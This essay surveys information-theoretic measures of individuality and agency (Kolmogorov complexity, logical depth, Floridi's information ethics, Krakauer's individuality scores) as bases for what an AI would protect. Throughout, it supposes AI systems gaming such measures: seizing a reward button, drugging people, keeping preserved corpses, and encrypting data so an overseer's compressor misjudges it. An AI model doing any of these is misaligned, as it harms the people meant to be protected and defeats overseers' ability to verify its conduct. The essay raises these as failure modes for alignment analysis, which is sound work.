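# Information-theoretic measures of individuality and agency as a basis for what an AI protects

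## Why anyone would want a formula for what an AI should protect

An information-theoretic measure of individuality or agency is a formula that takes a description of a system and returns a number. The number might measure how strongly the system's parts depend on one another, how much information it carries from its past into its future, or how much its actions change what happens to it. Biologists, neuroscientists and physicists devised many of these measures for other purposes, such as deciding where one organism stops and the next begins. A smaller literature is about whether an AI could use one to decide whom to protect. Such a formula is attractive because it need not mention humans, brains or feelings, so it might keep working in circumstances its inventors never considered. That omission is also the main reason to distrust it, because nothing in the formula guarantees that humans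 score well.

### Tegmark's challenge

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014), a short essay by an MIT physicist, gives arguments both for and against such formulas. Tegmark imagines an AI that keeps improving its understanding of the world and is programmed to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific account of human beings and finds no souls in it, so the instruction no longer specifies any action. Tegmark suspects that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way, because concepts like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" trace back to evolution and did not have to be rigorous to evolve. *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt from the book *Life 3.0*, repeats the example and still lists goal retention (keeping an AI's goals fixed while it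 grows more intelligent) as unsolved.

Tegmark argues that, quantum effects aside, a fully specified goal would state how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement reached earlier will usually not last. There are also more than a googolplex of possible arrangements, and the vast majority have no stars, planets or people, so human preferences are a poor guide to their value. Tegmark concludes that the only goals sure to stay well defined as the AI gets smarter are those stated in quantities that a physicist could in principle compute from the arrangement of particles.

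Tegmark names six candidates for a quantity to maximize. The first, entropy, fails because a closed system maximizes it without help and, ignoring gravity, ends in heat death, a uniform universe where nothing changes. The others are the fraction of all matter in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*; causal entropy, a proxy for how many futures remain open; the AI's ability to predict the future; the computing capacity of the universe; and the amount of consciousness in it, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi equates with integrated information, a measure of how far a whole exceeds its parts. Consciousness is a stronger candidate, because on most definitions a universe without any would have no meaning. But maximizing the total still seems too simple to Tegmark, who asks whether ten billion people in unbearable suffering are really better than nine billion happy ones.

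Tegmark makes no separate objection to the remaining four, but his general objection applies to them all. Nothing in physics singles out any of them as what "utility" ought to mean, and humans appear to be "a historical accident" rather than the optimum of any well-defined physics problem. An AI maximizing one of these quantities could therefore increase it by eliminating people and using their matter more effectively.

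The candidate about organisms fits this verdict badly, since a universe full of human matter would at least contain humans. But "human" is not a physical quantity until someone specifies which arrangements count, and under a careless specification a vat of cultured cells might count too. Tegmark offers no proof that people are not the optimum of anything, but the claim hardly needs one. A short formula would have to score highest, out of all possible arrangements, on those where people live good lives, and there is no evident reason to expect that of any formula on the list.

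The premise that only physical quantities are safe is weaker. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already described the same problem, in which an AI replaces its model of the world and its goal refers to things that the new model lacks. De Blanc's example is a physical goal, keeping a region of space at a set temperature, which the programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the AI switches from classical to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. Tegmark's "particle arrangements" seem no more secure against this problem.

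De Blanc also tried a repair, a program that searches for the translation between an AI's old and new models under which each best simulates the other. In the example, an AI believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five cells. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end, where common sense would put it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large models, but it shows that a goal can carry over to a new model without being stated in terms of physics.

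*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that everything humans value exists in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. People can keep their values when their model of low-level physics changes because they never defined those values at that level. According to a footnote, this explanation does not cover changes to the high-level model.

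Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations and agree on how to divide those observations into parts, but explain them with different internal concepts. One agent's concept is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other's if and only if it meets two conditions: the parts carry no further information about each other once its value is known, and any single part is enough to work out that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because it can be worked out from any chunk of the gas and accounts for everything the chunks have in common. So temperature, the goal of de Blanc's thermostat, may be more likely to carry over than the atoms used to define it. Such concepts do not always exist, however, and the theorem does not settle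 whether "person" is one.

Tegmark's premise therefore reduces to a reasonable demand that we define what matters without relying on one theory's list of what exists. Information theory suits this demand because its quantities require only variables and their probabilities, whatever the variables describe, though someone still has to choose the variables.

### The quantities

**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about a variable's state, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47.

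**Mutual information** measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. If a friend reports a fair coin toss and gets it wrong one time in ten, the report removes 0.53 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. If X and Y are two separate fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match, the coins share 0 bits. Someone who knows Z can work out either coin from the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) works through an example of this kind, in which three variables hold only two bits between them. Conditioning can also reduce the information shared. If X and Y are both copies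 of a single fair coin Z, they share 1 bit before Z is known and none afterwards. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) attributes the increase to synergy and the decrease to redundancy. Whether two parts of a system count as connected can therefore depend on what else the analyst holds fixed.

**Kolmogorov complexity**, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. It describes a single message, unlike entropy, which describes a source of messages. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the record of a million fair coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long.

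**Intervention** means setting part of a system to a chosen state and watching what changes, rather than only observing it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the difference with smoke and fire. If, for example, a building has smoke on one day in a hundred and fire causes it half the time, then seeing smoke raises the chance of fire from 0.5% to 50%, while switching on a smoke machine leaves it at 0.5%. Interventions can also show how shallow a system's apparent purpose is. In another of Levine's examples, a thermostat rewired from a heater to an air conditioner responds to a cold room by making it colder.

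**Coarse-graining** is the choice of which variables describe a system, and at what resolution. A temperature that is equally likely to lie anywhere in an eight-degree range has 3 bits of entropy when measured in whole degrees and 6.3 bits in tenths of a degree. *Complexity as information in spin-glass Gibbs states and metastates* (2021) notes that entropy grows without limit as the divisions get finer, but that this growth cancels in mutual information. Mutual information still depends on the choice of variables. For example, an analyst who records the two coins above but ignores Z finds no relation.

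### Three uses of a measure

Tegmark treats every candidate as something to maximize, but an AI's objective can use a number in three ways. An **identifier** determines who counts, and a separate rule determines how to treat them. A **constraint** marks what the AI may not damage while it pursues something else. A **target** is what the AI maximizes. The argument that humans are not the optimum of any physical quantity is a very strong objection to using a measure as a target, but a much weaker one to using it as an identifier, because a measure can pick people out today even if they don't have the highest possible value.

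*An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment* argues, roughly, that an AI should use a formula to identify what to protect, because formalizing human values looks "wickedly difficult" and a rule written around *Homo sapiens* would ignore the interests of aliens who are like humans but blue. The essay proposes looking for "well-integrated, internally well-aligned computation past a certain scale" and always taking the largest unit that qualifies, so that one person's two brain hemispheres do not count as two beings. Corporations would not qualify, because their members have conflicting aims. The author admits two likely errors. Young children might fall below the threshold, and a supercomputer might pass it, since the essay puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and the Frontier machine at about 10¹⁸. Both errors would be serious, because the one agreed test of the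 rule is that it should find people.

The obvious alternative to a formula is a list of traits, but philosophers disagree about which traits belong on it. Most discussion of AI systems' moral status focuses on sentience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a non-sentient AI could in principle still be a person, in the political sense of the philosopher John Rawls, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, proposes a practical framework for handling the uncertainty. It grades a system on phenomenal consciousness, affective valence (the capacity for suffering and flourishing), metacognitive awareness, self-narrative and agency, and attaches obligations to thresholds on each. Unlike a single number, the framework can deal with conflicting evidence, but it requires judgement at every step, which advocates of a formula hope to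 avoid.

Any of these schemes is open to gaming, because something can raise the measured quantity, or its reading, without producing the good it was meant to represent. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart's remark on monetary economics through Keith Hoskin's rewording to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. Researchers have tried to turn it into theorems only in recent years. Levine gives the familiar example of a company that wants its content recommender to benefit users but scores it by the time they spend on the platform, so material that leaves them angry or addicted can score well.

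Gaming takes a different form in each of the three uses. When the formula identifies whom to protect, gaming changes who qualifies. Systems that only appear to qualify may be included. Mikeda's example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose empathetic outputs look like signs of feeling, though its architecture gives no credible evidence of any. Real people may also be excluded if the AI's duties to them are burdensome and it can alter either them or the test. And an AI that serves whoever qualifies may prefer to create new members who are easier to satisfy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an AI that creates new humans for this reason, and suggests letting the existing members decide by consensus whom to admit next.

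When the score is a constraint, the AI only has to avoid lowering it, so the harm occurs in whatever the score omits. For example, if the rule protects the amount of information a person carries from one day to the next, an AI could keep that amount steady while the person is in constant pain. Using the score as a target is the most dangerous because the AI then searches for the highest value physics allows, which leads it to states nobody considered when they judged the measure sensible.

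### Four questions and five test objects

Four questions make it possible to compare proposals that share little else:

1. Does the measure pick out people and leave out junk?
2. Is its value fixed by the world or by the analyst's choices?
3. Can the AI's overseers estimate it from evidence that the AI cannot tamper with?
4. When something pushes the measure up, do the protected beings fare well?

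A measure can be well defined and still depend on the analyst's choices. The entropy of a temperature, for example, is well defined once the analyst has picked a resolution. Even a quantity that doesn't depend on such choices reaches the AI through sensors and records, which can be tampered with. *Embedded Agency* describes the standard failure, in which programmers press a reward button when they approve of what the AI does, and the AI learns to take control of the button. Having the AI consult people directly does not solve this, because people's preferences can be manipulated too. The survey imagines a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug, which an AI charged with satisfying human preferences would have a motive to hand out. It concludes that "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", and this concern also applies to a formula for what an AI should protect.

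Five objects show where a measure goes wrong. The first is a person, whom any acceptable measure must include, asleep or awake, infant or adult. The second is a disk of frozen random bits. *Measuring complexity* (2019) describes Shannon entropy as a measure of randomness, so a disk filled by coin tosses has as much entropy as any disk that size can have. No short program reproduces its contents either. Yet nothing happens on the disk, and nobody would mourn it. The third is a flame, which is constantly active. It holds its shape while the matter in it is replaced, draws in fuel and oxygen, and goes out if the supply stops. A flame is hard to exclude under several definitions of life.

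In an ant colony, a measure might identify each ant, the colony, or both as individuals. The scale matters because an AI that protects the colony may freely sacrifice ants.

The last case is two identical running copies of one program. Together they hold no more distinct information than one copy does, so whether they count as one or two depends on whether a measure counts the copies or the information in them. The literature is split on this. Mikeda treats every running instance as a separate subject. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, considers an AI that starts a thousand identical copies for a task and then shuts down 999 of them, and finds this much closer to closing browser tabs than to killing a thousand people. Companies already run such programs in large numbers, so an AI that applied the wrong position would either spend considerable resources guarding duplicates or delete many subjects.

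## Compression: valuing what cannot be described briefly

Measured by description length, two identical copies of a program count as barely more than one. Any program that prints a string x can be made to print it twice with a small addition, so K(x,x), the length of the shortest program that prints the pair, exceeds K(x) by only a few bits. An AI that valued things by the length of their shortest description would count deleting a duplicate as almost no loss.

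Valuing K would also mean putting a high value on noise, such as the frozen random disk, which is why Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, calls K a measure of randomness in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994). A genome or a book has a function that restricts what it can contain, so it holds less information than a random string of the same length. Bennett adds that if a collection of objects can be described concisely, the average K of the objects is very close to the collection's entropy. Burning down a library with its readers inside would therefore raise K, which makes K as bad a target as entropy, the first candidate Tegmark ruled out.

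Most proposals that start from description length therefore measure something other than the length itself.

### An organism as a region whose parts share information

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped to found the theory of K, suggested in 1970 that what marks out a living being is how much its parts have in common. Take a region of space and time and write the shortest program that describes all of it. Then cut the region up and write a separate shortest program for each part. If the region is an organism, the single program will be much shorter than the separate ones put together. For two parts, the saving is

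K(X:Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y).

Algorithmic mutual information is the counterpart of mutual information for single objects. Chaitin's *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* gives K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, the formal properties of entropy by requiring every program to mark its own end.

The shortest program that outputs two unrelated random strings of a million bits each is about two million bits long, so the strings share no information. The same is true of the two halves of the frozen random disk, so the definition rightly excludes it. The parts of an animal share a great deal of information because, as *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* points out, they all contain its full genome. Bennett estimates that distant parts of a higher organism share a hundred million bits or more. Although a crystal is orderly throughout, its two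 ends share only a few bits, mainly the orientation and phase of the lattice.

Chaitin's 1979 version divides an object into pieces no wider than a chosen diameter and tracks how the saving changes with that diameter, so organization becomes a function of scale. Chaitin's *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory*, published about three decades after the original proposal, uses the same idea to divide the world into separate things. Two objects are independent if the complexity of the pair is roughly the sum of their individual complexities. "My wife" and "my cat" are independent by this test, since describing them separately takes little more than describing them together. "My left foot" and "my right hand" are not, because a full account of what the hand has done would be nearly as long as an account of its owner's life.

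However, parts can share information without belonging to anything alive. The score is highest when X and Y are identical, so two disks filled with the same noise share all their information. Bennett gives two physical examples. Smashing glass produces a powder whose fracture surfaces match each other atom for atom. Copying random DNA with enzymes and stirring the result produces a soup in which two spoonfuls hold much less than twice the entropy of one. An AI told to maximize shared information could do so just by making copies.

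The definition is also vague about where one being ends and another begins. According to *Meta Math!*, two works by Bach share a lot of information, while a work by Bach and one by Shostakovich share little. By that standard, two people with the same language and nearly the same genome are far from independent. Ants in a colony are close relatives, so the ant and the colony both qualify as living beings, and so presumably do a family and the human species. A fresh corpse also qualifies, since its cells still carry the genome. Chaitin ends his sketch of the idea in *From Philosophy to Program Size* with "This needs much more work!" He also admits that he still does not know how to define a living being mathematically.

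### Logical depth

Bennett's own solution is to measure how long a short program takes to run, which he calls logical depth. He treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation, so that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Each extra bit is an ad hoc assumption that halves the plausibility of the explanation. With s = 20, any origin that takes fewer than d steps has roughly one chance in a million.

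A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The random disk is also shallow, since no program for it is much shorter than one that lists its contents, and that program is fast. The second million digits of π look random but have a short, slow program, which makes them a candidate for depth, though Bennett notes that nobody has proved they are deep. Among physical objects, a fossil is deep because it is implausible without a long evolution. An old rock may be shallow, if a computer could skip quickly through its long but uneventful ageing. Bennett suspects that the sun's hot, turbulent motion soon erases the details of its past, such as where its sunspots were, which would make it shallow. A flame should be shallow for the same reason, so depth probably excludes flames, which many definitions of life fail to do.

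Depth is also hard to fake quickly. Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process has only a low probability of turning shallow objects into deep ones. Neither the hammer nor the copying enzymes can produce depth. But the law only limits speed, so an AI with enormous computers could manufacture depth by running long, pointless calculations and storing the results. It would have good reason to do this if depth were its target.

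Depth has a worse flaw as a way of protecting people, which is that it measures evidence of a past regardless of whether anything is still going on. Bennett designed it to cover "functionally inert" objects, such as a book, a fossil or a dead body, because these too are implausible without a long history. When a physicist in the audience asked about a flask of bacteria that had just died, Bennett answered that it was probably still "pretty deep" and would become shallow only after it had decayed. An AI forbidden to reduce depth could therefore kill everyone without breaking the rule, as long as it preserved their bodies.

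It might not even need the bodies. Bennett argued that a beer-can pull-tab he found on the ground outside the conference hotel probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced it, because the tab was so implausible without one. How much deeper the civilization is depends partly on the computer used in the definition, since only a computer that can simulate many processes in parallel can produce the civilization's other plausible by-products without taking longer. Similarly, a flask of nutrients with one bacterium in it is far deeper than a flask with none, but the millions of descendants the bacterium soon produces add very little depth.

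### Depth as a moral value

*Universal Ethics*, by Vidal and Delahaye, bases an ethics for all agents, including robots and extraterrestrials, on logical depth. Its three commands are to preserve organized complexity, to increase it, and to promote things that do both, such as libraries. Vidal and Delahaye argue that killing a human being is wrong because each person is a unique construction of genes, learning and experience, with a depth that is "clearly very high" even if nobody can measure it. Hurting someone is wrong, in their view, because it damages that structure. They also argue that endangered species deserve special care because nobody could recover their complexity after extinction.

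The last argument is sound on its own terms. The others rely on an intuitive notion of richness that does not match the mathematics. According to Bennett's 2012 essay, padding a string with random digits barely changes its depth, and passing it through a noisy channel mainly lowers the significance level. A brain injury that scrambled much of what a person knew could therefore leave the person's depth almost intact. Chronic pain need not change it at all. Vidal and Delahaye justify valuing happiness indirectly, arguing that pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, but an AI might find a way to keep organisms intact without either.

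They list five possible goals for an agent in a world divided into components, such as people or countries. The agent could maximize the depth of everything taken together, or the sum, minimum, maximum or product of the components' separate depths. They do not choose among these, since any theory of value faces the same decision. The choice determines how much a copy adds. An exact duplicate barely changes the depth of the whole, the minimum or the maximum, but it doubles the component's contribution to the sum and squares its contribution to the product. The formula for depth gives no reason to prefer one result to the other.

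The same gap appears when they compare people. They concede that a strict application of the theory seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They reply that equal rights for all humans are the solution most compatible with democracy and therefore with "global social efficiency". Human readers may well accept this, but it is a political judgement that cannot be derived from calculating running times, so an AI that had only the formula would rank people.

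### Floridi's information objects

The philosopher Luciano Floridi reaches a still wider conclusion without measuring anything. His theory of information ethics holds that everything that exists has at least minimal intrinsic worth because it is an information object, meaning a package of data together with the rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn, for example, is defined by its colour, its position and the moves open to it, so a cork could replace the carved piece. In the paper that founded the theory, Floridi treats being as more fundamental than life, and entropy as more fundamental than pain. He uses "entropy" to mean any destruction or corruption of an information object, not the thermodynamic quantity.

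In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Floridi imagines Mary, an ordinary human being whom everyone agrees to respect, and removes her properties one at a time until she is a brainless body. Kant's explanation for respecting Mary is that she is rational. Many people would still feel that the brainless body deserves some respect, and Kant's theory cannot explain why. Saying that all living things matter does not solve the problem, in Floridi's opinion, because it is arbitrary to protect life for its own sake but not existence. If every such limit is arbitrary, the only defensible position is that everything that exists deserves some respect.

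The published criticism is mostly of this argument. Himma, in *There's something about Mary* (2004), finds Floridi's arguments insufficient and his conclusion implausible by ordinary intuitions. Brey, in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* (2008), agrees that Floridi has given no convincing case for universal intrinsic worth, but thinks much of the theory would still hold if it were based on respect instead of value. Doyle, in *A critique of information ethics*, objects that Floridi gives no adequate reason to extend the moral community beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences.

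Doyle's stopping point does not look arbitrary, because a being that can suffer, unlike a pawn, can be worse off from its own point of view. Respect for the brainless Mary also has other explanations, such as who she used to be or how her family feels, and neither applies to a disk of random bits.

Floridi's theory would also be hard for an AI to use in practice. He warns readers not to confuse information objects with the quantities of information theory, so the theory produces no number that an AI could use as a target. It also excludes nothing when used to identify what to protect, since the person, the disk and the flame all qualify. Nearly every action destroys some information object, so the AI would need to rank them, and "minimal worth" provides no ranking.

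### Unique information

yun dong (2025), in *Information and Ethical Value*, does supply a number. This is a minor post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality. It drew a score of 1 and no comments, and it matters mainly because it turns a common intuition into an explicit formula. Burning the last copy of a manuscript, losing a species and letting a person die all destroy information that exists nowhere else. The post values an entity X, relative to a system S, as

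IV(X→S) = I(X|S) × e(X→S).

I(X|S) is the amount of information needed to describe X to someone who already knows S, so it corresponds to a conditional form of K. The factor e, between 0 and 1, represents how far that information serves S's goals. yun dong proposes estimating I(X|S) by having a large AI model compress a description of X as much as possible, leaving out anything the model could already supply.

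The formula explains why total, permanent amnesia seems close to death, and why losing the last copy of something is much worse than losing one copy among thousands. But the information term does not distinguish a mind from noise, since nothing in S helps predict the contents of a disk of random data. Only e can exclude the disk, and the post gives no method for calculating e beyond comparing it to the cosine of an angle between the information and the system's goals. A cosine can be negative, but e stops at zero, so a newly engineered plague has at worst no value, when it should have negative value.

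The post estimates that the structure of a brain contains between 10 gigabytes and 1 terabyte of information, and that its momentary state, which includes consciousness, contains under 10 megabytes. It concludes that momentary consciousness matters far less than memory and personality. On those figures, consciousness makes up at most 0.1% of the total, so an AI using the information term as a constraint could anaesthetize everyone forever with little measured loss. People who think for themselves score higher than conformists, and the post suggests that an obedient child who never thinks independently is "not fully living". Infants, who have learned little, would presumably score lower still.

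What S contains matters even more. If S includes the AI's own knowledge, then I(X|S) falls as the AI gets to know someone, and a complete brain scan would reduce it to almost nothing. Discarding the people the AI understood best would then count as the smallest loss. Copies raise a similar problem. If two copies of a program exist, each adds nothing to a world that contains the other, so the AI may delete either one, even though deleting both would lose the program entirely. Avoiding this requires a rule for dividing credit among copies, a question that comes up again with Hendrycks's *Eigenism*.

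### What an overseer could prove

Even if one of these quantities were the right thing to protect, someone would still have to measure it. K is uncomputable, which means no program can take an arbitrary string and return its K. A short program that might print the string could still be running after a trillion steps, and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish.

K also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every K by at most a constant, because one computer can simulate another if it has the right instructions. Bennett estimates that this constant is typically a few thousand bits between simple machines, which is negligible for something as large as a brain. But at Bennett's lecture, a questioner imagined a computer whose operating system prints the human genome when someone presses "H". Bennett replied that nobody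 could fairly call such a machine simple, and that the constant would then be as large as the information in the genome. The AI compressor in yun dong's proposal is a machine of this kind. Its constant is roughly the size of the model, which may be hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, within the range that the post gives for a human brain.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem is a more surprising obstacle. If a formal system proves only truths and its axioms and rules take N bits to write down, it can never prove that a particular string's K is greater than L once L is much larger than N. The argument uses a program that searches through every possible proof in the system until it finds one showing that some string's K is greater than L, then prints that string and stops. The program's length is N bits for the axioms and rules, about log₂ L bits to specify L, and a constant c for the search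 routine. If such a proof existed and L were greater than this total, the program would describe the string in fewer than L bits, which would contradict the proof.

Almost every string of a billion bits has a K close to a billion, but mathematicians working from axioms that fit on a page cannot prove this for any particular string. They can only prove that a string is simpler than it looks, by finding a short program that outputs it. An overseer with a compressor has the same problem, because the size of the compressed file is only an upper bound on K and a shorter description may exist. For example, a gigabyte of zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key has a tiny K, since a short program containing the key and the cipher can regenerate the file. A compressor without the key can't shrink it, so the overseer would measure a gigabyte of irreducible content. An AI could produce any number of these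 files, and only the AI would know that they encoded nothing but zeros.

The information shared between parts is even harder to estimate, because K(X:Y) is a difference between values of K, and upper bounds on those values give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference. If someone encrypted the same file twice with different keys, the two results would share nearly all their information, but an ordinary compressor would detect none of it.

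The incompleteness theorem does not prevent an overseer from proving that a string is deep. The overseer can run every program up to a certain length for d steps, collect those that print the string, and look for a version of each that is at least s bits shorter. If the string is deep, this search eventually succeeds. Bennett notes in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* that proving a deep object deep takes exponential effort, but that there is no way to prove a shallow object shallow. The reverse is true of K, so depth is the better measure for an overseer who wants evidence that something is rich. In practice, the search is too large to carry out, since a string of only 300 bits has more candidate programs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

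Encrypted zeros are shallow because a short, fast program generates them, and an overseer who mistook them for noise would also call them shallow. But a mind stored in encrypted form looks like noise too, so the overseer could wrongly call it shallow. Bennett accepts that at any time some things will look more random and less deep than they are. In other cases, the error lies in the definition itself. Let x be a deep string and r a random one of the same length, and make y by flipping each bit of x wherever r has a 1. With high probability, r and y are both random and shallow, although together they are enough to recover x. If r and y were stored on separate disks, an AI that checked each disk separately would find nothing worth keeping on either.

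Like K, depth is uncomputable. It also depends more heavily on the choice of machine than K does, because one computer may need about t² steps to do what another does in t, so a million steps on one could be a trillion on the other. The analyst also has to pick a significance level, and *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) constructs an infinite sequence of strings whose depth depends sharply on that choice.

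Defenders of these measures think they can be useful despite being uncomputable. Vidal and Delahaye point out that researchers already use approximations of K in many applications, and hope for similar tools for depth. Zenil, in a preprint on computational ethics, considers an uncomputable framework desirable as a global guide because it leaves the meaning of the good open-ended, with restricted versions for everyday decisions. Zenil also insists that an AI should adopt only a framework that humans are willing to adopt themselves. Approximations of K work well on ordinary data, but nobody has arranged that data to make the compressor's output misleading. An AI whose objective depended on that output would have a reason to arrange data in this way.

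## Information carried from past to future

Logical depth and shared description length both apply to an object at a single moment, so a well-preserved corpse can score about as well as a living body. Unlike a corpse, a living body keeps replacing its matter, yet its state in the morning is still a good guide to its state that evening. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) builds on this by defining an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. The published version (2020), under the same title, keeps the formulas but changes some of their interpretations.

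Most biological definitions of an individual start from a feature such as a cell membrane, an immune system or the ability to reproduce. Such definitions fit some cases poorly, since most worker ants never reproduce, a virus cannot copy itself without a host cell, and a human body contains roughly as many microbes as human cells. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that these features are only ways particular organisms hold together. They want a procedure for identifying individuals that visitors to another planet could apply without knowing what kind of life to expect. In their theory, individuality comes in degrees, can appear at any scale from molecules to cultures, and can be nested, so a cell, a person and a society may all be individuals at once.

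### Three scores

The analyst first divides the world into a system, S, and its environment, E. S′ is the system's next state. Together, S and E provide I(S,E;S′) bits of information about S′, and this total splits in two ways:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S)

I(S,E;S′) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E)

The top line credits the system with everything its own state could have predicted and leaves the remainder to the environment. The bottom line credits the environment first. Three of the four terms become measures:

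- Organismal individuality, I(S′;S), is how well the system's present state predicts its next state.
- Colonial individuality, I(S′;S|E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- Environmental determination, I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

The names reflect Krakauer and colleagues' view of adaptation. They expect a complex organism to have already inherited or learned a lot of information about its surroundings. Many microbes hold little such information and regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

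The two splits differ whenever S and E overlap in what they predict, or predict something only in combination. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates these cases by dividing the total into four parts: one unique to the system, one unique to the environment, a shared part available from either alone, and a complementary part available only from both together. Organismal individuality is the system's unique part plus the shared part. Colonial individuality is the system's unique part plus the complementary part, and environmental determination is the environment's unique part plus the complementary part.

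Researchers do not agree on how to calculate these parts. Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts has to be defined separately. Critics found Williams and Beer's definition counterintuitive, and by 2020 there were several replacements but no consensus. The journal *Entropy* devoted a special issue to the subject, *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from MultiSource Interactions*. The dispute does not affect the three scores, which are ordinary mutual informations. But calculating how much of a person's organismal score is the person's own, and how much only mirrors the surroundings, requires the disputed parts.

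The labels are less settled than the formulas. In the 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues linked single organisms to I(S′;S|E), which the 2020 paper calls colonial. They linked colonies to the difference I(S′;S) − I(S′;S|E), which they expected to be high when a system and its environment act in synergy. But this difference equals the shared part minus the complementary part, so synergy lowers it.

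### Four one-bit systems

To illustrate the scores, Krakauer and colleagues use a model with two units, a system and an environment, each of which is either +1 or −1. Leaving out a constant bias, the probability that the system's next state is +1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), where x = aS + bE + cSE.

The number a sets how strongly the system follows its own last state, b how strongly it follows the environment, and c how strongly it responds to the two in combination. If one of these is large and the others are zero, the system is simple enough to score by hand. The last row of the table uses the paper's setting for an environment with memory, which keeps its state in about 98% of steps.

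| One-bit system | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen random bit (large a) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A lamp that a coin toss either switches or leaves alone (large c) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A two-way weathervane in a wind that changes at random (large b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same weathervane in a wind with memory (large b) | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |

The lamp is an example of exclusive-or, the operation that returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If S and E are fair and independent bits, neither alone helps to predict the next state, but together they determine it, as with the two coins and the record of whether they match. All the information is complementary, so the organismal score is 0, while the colonial score and the environment's score are both 1 bit. Exclusive-or also produced the flipped bits that hid Bennett's deep string, and it can hide a mind in a similar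 way. If an AI re-encrypted a mind at every step with a new random key, an overseer without the keys would measure an organismal score of 0.

The published parameter sweeps cover the cases between these extremes. When c is zero and the environment is random, organismal and colonial individuality are indistinguishable where the system's memory dominates, because both consist of information unique to the system. They separate as c rises to 5. Colonial individuality is then clearest where a and b are low, and organismal individuality remains only where a is high. At high c, environmental determination nearly equals colonial individuality, as it does for the lamp. Giving the environment a memory turns much of the environmental score into organismal score, which Krakauer and colleagues interpret as the system adapting to its environment.

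A weathervane is an odd example of adaptation, but it scores 0.87 bits because the wind rarely changes, so its current direction is a good guide to its next one. If an AI dictated a person's thoughts according to a consistent policy, that person would score well for the same reason. The colonial score rules out the weathervane, whose direction adds no information once the wind is known, but a lamp controlled by coin tosses gets the maximum colonial score.

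### Memory without life

A frozen disk of n random bits has S′ = S, so it scores n bits on both individuality measures, the maximum for a system of n bits, and 0 on environmental determination. Krakauer and colleagues treat a system's passing forward close to the maximum information as evidence of individuality. By that standard the disk is a perfect individual, although it does not qualify as one under Chaitin's measure.

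They partly answer this by adding that an individual needs some robustness or error correction, and that this self-preserving quality separates biological from merely physical phenomena. But the requirement is not part of any of the three formulas, and it partly conflicts with them. A body whose temperature drifts from day to day passes on some information about temperature, while a body that stays at exactly 37°C passes on none, because its temperature is never uncertain.

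The disk's score also depends on where the probabilities come from. If they come from many disks with different contents, each disk's present state predicts its next state perfectly, and the score is n bits. But the theory requires repeated measurements over time, and a single disk recorded over time never changes, so its entropy and score are both 0. A person's genome likewise adds a great deal to the score if the analyst compares many people, but almost nothing if the analyst follows one person through life. The length of the time step also matters. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities they look for are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals. They hope that the search for individuals will reveal the right variables and timescale, but leave the search algorithm to future work.

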